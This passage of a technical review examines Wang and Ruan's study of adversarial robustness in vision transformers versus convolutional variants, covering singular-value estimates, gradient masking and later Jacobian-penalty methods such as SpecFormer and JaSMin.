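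This is compatible with a large singular value in the first layer. The singular value measures how much one layer can amplify its input, while Islam and colleagues measured the total deviation after each layer. If four layers multiply a perturbation by 5, 2, 2 and 1.5, the deviation after each layer is 5, 10, 20 and 30 times the original. It is largest after the last layer, even though that layer amplifies least. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a layer that enlarges the tokens and the perturbation equally has a large singular value but leaves the similarity unchanged. The attack also makes late divergence likely, because it targets the final class token.

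To find where the damage could be stopped, Islam and colleagues identified the neurons that mattered for attacked images but not for clean ones, and scaled down their activity. Doing this in layer 0 alone restored most of the accuracy. When they started from the last layer and worked backwards, accuracy stayed near zero until they included much earlier layers. In their main tests, the defence raised ViT-B's accuracy under PGD-100 from 11.7% to 71.3% and lowered its accuracy on clean images by 2.3 points. They tested it against standard attacks, and an attacker who knew about the defence might do better.

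This supports Wang and Ruan's emphasis on the first layer more than their emphasis on the last. A less sensitive last layer might still help, since suppressing selected neurons is different from reducing a singular value. The MLPs were also disturbed earlier and more widely than the attention operations, a difference that one singular value per block cannot show.

Attacks that flip bits in the network's stored weights offer a partial parallel. Zhou, Kundu and colleagues (2024), in *What makes vision transformers robust towards bit flip attack*, found that the flipped bits were concentrated in the classification layer and in the MLPs of the first and last several blocks, and that protecting the first blocks helped most. This is only indirect evidence for Wang and Ruan's claim, because these attacks change weights rather than pixels.

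### The larger models

Wang and Ruan attacked 20 larger models with FGSM, with seven-step PGD under two norms, and with CW. These are some of the results, in per cent except for the last column:

| Model | Patch size | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 ($L_\infty$) | PGD-7 ($L_2$) | CW | Estimated singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S1 | 16 | 67.6 | 21.3 | 13.5 | 26.7 | 5.9 | 812.69 |
| CoViT-S1 | 16 | 73.4 | 25.4 | 17.3 | 34.1 | 14.4 | 242.78 |
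| ViT-M1 | 16 | 87.7 | 41.5 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 4.9 | 236.21 |
| CoViT-M1 | 16 | 88.1 | 33.6 | 18.5 | 42.2 | 5.1 | 93.21 |
| ViT-M3 | 32 | 85.3 | 47.8 | 35.6 | 51.9 | 10.3 | 139.23 |
| CoViT-M5 | 32 | 86.1 | 41.6 | 30.3 | 48.0 | 15.2 | 78.70 |
| ViT-L | 32 | 84.8 | 46.1 | 34.7 | 49.9 | 9.4 | 111.38 |
| CoViT-L2 | 32 | 85.3 | 46.6 | 35.7 | 52.8 | 9.6 | 37.26 |

The medium models fit the paper's main claim best. ViT-M1 beat CoViT-M1 by about 8 points under both FGSM and $L_\infty$ PGD. CoViT-M1 did better under CW, but only by 0.2 points, which would be within sampling error even if all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were used. Other pairs differ more under CW, where CoViT-M5 scored 15.2% and ViT-M3 scored 10.3%. The largest models don't fit the claim, because CoViT-L2 beat ViT-L under all four attacks.

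There are 21 possible pairs of a ViT and a CoViT with the same size group and patch size, if the two shallowest small models of each kind are kept separate from the deeper ones. The ViT did better in 18 pairs under FGSM, 16 under $L_\infty$ PGD and 17 under $L_2$ PGD, but in only one under CW. The reversal under CW is therefore consistent, although some models appear in more than one pair and Wang and Ruan report no repeated training runs.

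In all 21 pairs, the CoViT has the lower estimated singular value. The estimate therefore matches the CW results on which architecture is more robust, and mostly differs from the FGSM and PGD results. It ranks individual models much less successfully. CoViT-L2 has the lowest estimate and scored 9.6% under CW, while CoViT-S1 has an estimate more than six times as high and scored 14.4%.

Computing exact singular values for these models was out of reach, since Wang and Ruan give the size of the Jacobian as 65,536 by 65,536. They used an upper bound instead, averaged over 50 images:

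$$\|J\|_2\le\sqrt{\|J\|_1\,\|J\|_\infty}$$

Here $\|J\|_1$ is the largest column sum of absolute values and $\|J\|_\infty$ is the largest row sum. For an $n$ by $n$ matrix, this bound can be up to $\sqrt n$ times the true value. At this size $\sqrt n$ is 256, while the highest estimate among the 20 models is only 27 times the lowest.

The possible error is also larger for attention than for convolution, because every attention output can depend on every token. With a filter of size 3 and tokens of length 512, each convolution output depends on at most 1,536 numbers, so the bound can be too high by a factor of at most 39. Some of the gap between ViTs and CoViTs may therefore come from the estimate. The exact values for the tiny models are also higher for ViTs, but among the one-head and one-filter models the ViT's mean is only about 12% higher. Wang and Ruan concede that using the upper bound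 compromises the experiment as a test of their theory.

Patch size had at least as much effect as the choice between attention and convolution. Medium models with 32-pixel patches did better under every attack than those of the same architecture with 16-pixel patches. For ViTs, the gain under $L_\infty$ PGD was about 9 points, while the difference between ViT-M1 and the CoViTs with 16-pixel patches was 6 to 8 points. It is uncertain whether this carries over to ordinary photographs, because the experiments used images enlarged sevenfold, in which a 16-pixel patch is little more than two original pixels wide.

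Wang and Ruan also conclude that robustness grows as models become deeper and gain parameters. The FGSM and PGD results broadly support this, though the shallow models were hard to train and started from a lower clean accuracy. The conclusion doesn't hold for the CoViTs under CW, where CoViT-S1 scored almost three times as high as CoViT-M1.

### Does attention help only against weak attacks?

The results for the tiny models support the claim that self-attention harms robustness under PGD, since the CoViTs beat the ViTs under PGD-20. Most of the larger ViTs beat their CoViT counterparts under PGD, but Wang and Ruan used only seven steps for those models. Either the model size or the number of steps could therefore explain the different result. Wang and Ruan don't report PGD-20 on the larger models or PGD-7 on the tiny ones, either of which would have helped separate the two effects.

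The attacks' settings make them even harder to rank by strength. In the $L_2$ version of PGD-7, seven steps of 0.2 cover at most 1.4, so an attack that starts from the clean image never reaches its budget of 2. It fooled fewer images than single-step FGSM in all 20 models. In the $L_\infty$ version, the step is as large as the budget of 2/255 (the paper prints 2/225, probably by mistake). If this attack starts from the clean image, it can only move each pixel up or down by the full amount or leave it unchanged.

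The CW attack left few images correctly classified, but it sets no limit on how much it can change an image, so those accuracies are hard to interpret without the distance between each original image and its attacked version. TrustAI's code records that distance, but Wang and Ruan publish only the accuracies. They list the reliance on attacks among the paper's limitations.

Another possible reason for the pattern is that FGSM and PGD work badly on attention. Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, traced the problem to the softmax in every attention block. Softmax weights each token in proportion to the exponential of its score. If one score exceeds the others by more than about 100, the other weights are so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. One token then receives all the weight, and the gradient through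 the attention weights vanishes. The attacker gets a misleading gradient and the network looks more robust than it is, an effect known as gradient masking.

Jain and Dutta countered this by scaling down the scores before the softmax, with a separate factor for each block that their method finds automatically. They tested it on an adversarially trained ViT-B16 and CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255:

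| Attack | Robust accuracy, standard attack (%) | Robust accuracy, with rescaled attention (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66.48 | 61.04 | 5.44 |
| PGD-20 | 63.14 | 58.21 | 4.93 |
| PGD-100 | 61.10 | 58.01 | 3.09 |
| CW | 59.98 | 57.73 | 2.25 |

The rescaling also alters the classifier slightly, but clean accuracy fell by only 0.12 points. The gap remained after 1,000 steps of PGD and grew as Wang and Ruan added attention blocks.

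Gradient masking could therefore produce much of what Wang and Ruan saw. It inflates ViTs' measured accuracy most under FGSM and short PGD attacks and less under CW, and it comes from the attention softmax, which CoViTs lack. Among the medium models, the ViTs' lead of 6 to 8 points is only a little larger than the effect Jain and Dutta measured. But Jain and Dutta's network was bigger, pre-trained and adversarially trained, so their figures may not apply to Wang and Ruan's models, and nobody has tested those models with their method. If masking did occur in them, the ViTs' true accuracy under CW would also be lower than measured, and the CoViTs' lead under that attack would be wider.

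Masking probably doesn't explain every result in favour of ViTs. Shao and colleagues also found them more robust than CNNs under transfer attacks, in which the attacker designs the change on one network and tries it on another. These attacks don't use the target's gradients, although their success depends on how similar the two networks are.

Wang and Ruan suggest that convolution resists strong attacks because it is translation invariant, meaning that it responds to a pattern the same way wherever the pattern appears. They did not test this, and they cite Benz and colleagues, who attribute CNNs' lower robustness to the same property. Different parts may also matter in networks trained to resist attacks. *Towards Robust Vision Transformers* found that, in their early layers, adversarially trained ViTs rely more on global than on local relations between patches, and it suggests that CNN-style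 components may be incompatible with such networks.

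## Who has taken up the paper, and does controlling singular values make transformers more robust?

Few researchers have cited Wang and Ruan's paper. Crossref, the registry most academic publishers use to issue permanent identifiers (DOIs), listed two citations as of January 2026. This is an undercount, because Crossref records a citation only if the citing work has an entry there, its publisher has supplied the reference list, and Crossref can match the reference to a DOI. Preprints on arXiv get their DOIs from a different registry, and some large machine-learning conferences issue none.

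At least three papers cite the work. Ruan co-wrote two of them: *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (Fu Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which deals with changes such as rotating an image, and *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization* (Yin and Ruan, 2024). In the third, Islam and colleagues, who are outside Ruan's group, traced attacks through a ViT layer by layer. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a direct critique.

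### The released code

Wang and Ruan released their code through TrustAI's public repository, and a companion paper, *ODE4ViTRobustness*, describes the code as a tool for others to use. dblp's *BibTeX records* list the companion paper under Wang, Ruan and Xiangyu Yin in the 2023 volume of *Software Impacts*, a journal for research software.

One part of the tool trains a network, another attacks it, and a third splits it into a tree of modules and finds the largest singular value of each module's Jacobian. The user can stop the split at whole encoder blocks or continue down to the operations inside them. The tree leaves out any operation that the programmer did not define as a PyTorch module, so the user has to check what is missing. The attacks include AutoAttack, for which the 2022 paper gives no results.

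TrustAI acknowledges that the exact calculation runs out of computing resources on large models. A 65,536 by 65,536 Jacobian, for one layer and one image, has 4.3 billion entries and takes up about 17 gigabytes. The tool offers only the loose upper bound that Wang and Ruan used for such models. TrustAI said it would consider a more efficient method in future, but it last updated the code in April 2023.

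Power iteration is a standard way around this problem. It repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the Jacobian and then by its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction the Jacobian stretches most, without writing out the whole matrix. In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) used this method on ViT-B to measure the Jacobian of everything after the patch embedding at every test image in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Wang and Ruan's comparison of larger models could therefore be repeated with much better estimates.

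### Penalising the attention weights

Other researchers have tested the idea behind the paper by training networks to have smaller singular values. Like Wang and Ruan, they started from Kim and colleagues' proof that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant. They seem to have reached the idea independently, so their results are evidence about the idea rather than the paper's influence.

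Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, wrote that earlier theory on attention had not made an explicit link to robustness, which is the link Wang and Ruan had tried to make two years before. SpecFormer keeps standard attention and adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_{l,h}\Big[\sigma_{\max}^2(W^Q_{l,h})+\sigma_{\max}^2(W^K_{l,h})+\sigma_{\max}^2(W^V_{l,h})\Big]$$

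The sum runs over every layer $l$ and head $h$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The matrices $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ produce the queries, keys and values. Unlike the Jacobian that Wang and Ruan measured, they don't change from image to image. Power iteration reduces the computation, but training still took 1.5 times as long as usual, or 2.5 times as long with adversarial training.

To connect the weights with the Jacobian, Hu and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of one attention layer within a distance $\delta_0$ of an input $X$ made of $N$ tokens:

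$$N(N+1)\,\big(\|X\|_F+\delta_0\big)^2\,\|W^V\|_2\,\big(\|W^Q\|_2\|W^K\|_2+1\big)$$

Here $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of $X$. Smaller weight matrices give a smaller bound, but the bound is still very large. With 196 patches, $N(N+1)$ is 38,612. If layer normalisation gives each token of 768 numbers a squared length of about 768, $\|X\|_F^2$ is about 150,000, and the product of these two factors is nearly six billion before the weights are included. The formula also fails for tokens very close to zero, because it approaches zero while the true constant is at least $\|W^V\|_2$. Normalised tokens don't get that small, however.

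The penalty's effect therefore has to be judged by experiment. Hu and colleagues trained seven models of four types on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They report that, under standard training, the penalty beat the best alternative by an average of 8.96 points against FGSM, 3.49 against PGD and 2.36 against AutoAttack.

The first two averages seem to mix up FGSM and PGD results. The FGSM and PGD columns are in the opposite order in the results for the larger models than in those for the smaller ones, and ignoring this change reproduces the published averages exactly. With the columns matched correctly, the average gains are 4.56 points against FGSM and 7.88 against PGD.

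With adversarial training, the reported gains are smaller, at 1.69 points against CW, 1.26 against PGD and 0.50 against AutoAttack. The ViT-B results depend heavily on the test. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of the ordinary model, then that of the penalised one.

| Training and data | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 92.97 → 96.51 | 31.88 → 52.91 | 9.12 → 10.39 |
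| Standard, CIFAR-100 | 78.24 → 85.73 | 14.14 → 27.48 | 5.91 → 6.58 |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 | 82.70 → 87.22 | 52.65 → 52.55 | 48.27 → 48.80 |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-100 | 61.18 → 54.91 | 30.16 → 27.73 | 26.14 → 22.80 |

The PGD attack on the standard models used only two steps and a budget of 2/255. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy by 21 points against this attack but by little more than one point against AutoAttack, so most of the apparent improvement disappears under the stronger attack. With adversarial training on CIFAR-100, the penalised model did worse on every measure, including clean accuracy. On full ImageNet, the penalty raised ViT-B's accuracy by about 2 points against FGSM and less than 1 against PGD.

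Hu and colleagues also tested the attention that Kim and colleagues had designed to be Lipschitz on all inputs. Under standard training, it was less robust to FGSM than ordinary attention in 19 of 21 comparisons. Hu and colleagues suggest that such constraints can be too strict and limit what a network can learn. A finite Lipschitz constant, which Wang and Ruan's Theorem 1 establishes for ViTs, therefore does not guarantee robustness in practice.

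### Bounds that take account of where attention falls

Bounds built from weight norms treat all images of the same size and magnitude alike. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) extends the approach to a whole encoder with $L$ layers and $h$ heads:

$$\|J\|_2\le\prod_{l=1}^{L}(1+a_l+m_l)$$

The attention term $a_l$ is the product of the largest spectral norm among the heads' value matrices, the spectral norm of the matrix that combines the heads, and $\sqrt h$. The term $m_l$ is the product of the spectral norms of the MLP's two weight matrices. The overall product has the same form as the layer-by-layer version of Wang and Ruan's bound, with a 1 in each factor for the residual addition, but it leaves out the query and key matrices. Larger query and key matrices can make the attention weights arbitrarily sensitive to a perturbation, so the inequality cannot hold for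 standard attention in general.

Yudin and colleagues include this reaction explicitly. Let $P$ be the matrix of attention weights, with one row $p$ for each token. The Jacobian of the softmax at that row is

$$M(p)=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{T}$$

and it measures how fast attention moves when the scores change. If a token divides its attention between two others in the proportions $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the largest singular value of $M(p)$ is $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. An even split gives 0.5, the highest value possible. A split of 99 to 1 gives about 0.02, because a small change in the scores hardly moves the weights. Attention spread evenly over 196 patches gives only 1/196. The softmax is therefore least sensitive when attention is either concentrated on one token or spread thinly over many.

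For one head, the new bound is

$$\|J\|_2\le\|W^V\|_2\Big(\|P\|_2+2\,\|X\|_2^2\,\|A\|_2\,\max_i\|M(p_i)\|_2\Big)$$

where $A$ is the product of the query and key matrices divided by $\sqrt d$. The first term covers the change in the values that a token averages, and the second covers the change in the weights of that average.

Hu and colleagues' bound grows faster with the number of patches, $N$, than some other bounds do. It contains a factor that grows with $N^2$, and $\|X\|_F^2$ usually grows with $N$ as well. An earlier bound by Castin, Ablin and Peyré grows only with $\sqrt N$. Yudin and colleagues' bound can grow in proportion to $N$, because $\|X\|_2^2$ can. Doubling the height and width of an image quadruples the number of patches, which multiplies $N^2$ by 16, $N$ by 4 and $\sqrt N$ by 2.

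At realistic sizes, however, the softmax term can matter more than the rate of growth. Two tokens that are single numbers, with every weight matrix equal to 1, are enough to see why:

| | Tokens 0 and 10 | Tokens 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True largest singular value | 25.5 | 1.42 |
| Yudin and colleagues' bound | 101 | 1.50 |
| Castin, Ablin and Peyré's bound | 520 | 520 |
| Hu and colleagues' bound | 1,200 | 2,172 |

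In the first case, the token with value 0 splits its attention evenly and is very sensitive. In the second, both tokens give nearly all their attention to the larger one, so the true sensitivity is small. Only the bound that uses the attention weights decreases with it. Yudin and colleagues found the same advantage in the larger model ViT-L, where their bound was tighter than the earlier ones across all heads and layers on 5,000 ImageNet images with 196 patches each.

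### What happens when the Jacobian does shrink

Yudin and colleagues turned the softmax term into a training penalty called JaSMin. For each head, it finds the token whose attention is most sensitive and penalises the logarithm of an upper bound on $\|M(p)\|_2$. This pushes attention either to concentrate on one token or to spread over many. A second version, with a setting $k$ above 1, compares the most sensitive direction of the softmax with a less sensitive one and favours attention spread evenly over at least $k$ tokens.

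They fine-tuned ViT-B on CIFAR-100 with each penalty and, for comparison, with SpecFormer's. The figures are averages over three runs, in per cent, with the attack budget in brackets:

| Training | Clean | FGSM (2/255) | PGD (2/255) | PGD (4/255) | AutoAttack (2/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.05 | 46.64 | 27.47 | 13.11 | 2.10 |
| SpecFormer's penalty | 90.06 | 44.90 | 28.08 | 12.61 | 3.05 |
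| JaSMin, first version | 88.83 | 48.28 | 32.58 | 18.90 | 3.62 |
| JaSMin, $k=10$ | 91.08 | 48.90 | 30.29 | 15.47 | 2.45 |

SpecFormer's penalty made little difference here, although Hu and colleagues had reported a gain of 13 points under PGD for the same type of model and data. One likely reason is that Hu and colleagues started with a weaker model. Without the penalty, their ViT-B reached only 78.24% accuracy on clean images, compared with 91.05% for Yudin and colleagues' model. The penalty raised that clean accuracy by more than 7 points, so it may have helped mainly by improving a poorly trained model.

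The measured Jacobians fit this explanation. JaSMin, the penalty that clearly improved robust accuracy, also considerably reduced the largest singular value of the network's Jacobian, while SpecFormer's penalty left its average about the same. This is better evidence for Wang and Ruan's idea than their own comparison of ViTs with CoViTs, because only the training differs between the models.

But the improvement is modest. The first version of JaSMin gained 5 to 6 points of accuracy under PGD and lost 2 points of clean accuracy, but the PGD attack took only four steps. Accuracy under AutoAttack was below 4%. Hu and colleagues' ViT-B, trained adversarially without any penalty, reached 26.14% under AutoAttack on the same data, though its clean accuracy was much lower.

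Gradient masking may complicate these results, because attention that rests almost entirely on one token also misled the attacks in Jain and Dutta's experiments. But masking inflated accuracy most under FGSM, while JaSMin helped more under PGD. On Imagenette, one JaSMin setting lowered accuracy under FGSM from 70.12% to 68.67% but raised it from 15.13% to 20.67% under the stronger PGD attack and from 6.86% to 10.62% under AutoAttack. Jain and Dutta's attack, which rescales the attention scores, would test for masking more directly.

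A more drastic way to control the Jacobian is to remove attention, as LipShiFT (2025) does to verify, or certify, robustness. As Yudin and colleagues note, it belongs to a family of designs that replace attention with shifting, which passes some of each patch's numbers to neighbouring patches. A shift only moves numbers, so it cannot enlarge a perturbation, whatever the image. Attention has no such fixed limit, and a certificate for it must also cover every way the attacker could redirect the attention weights.
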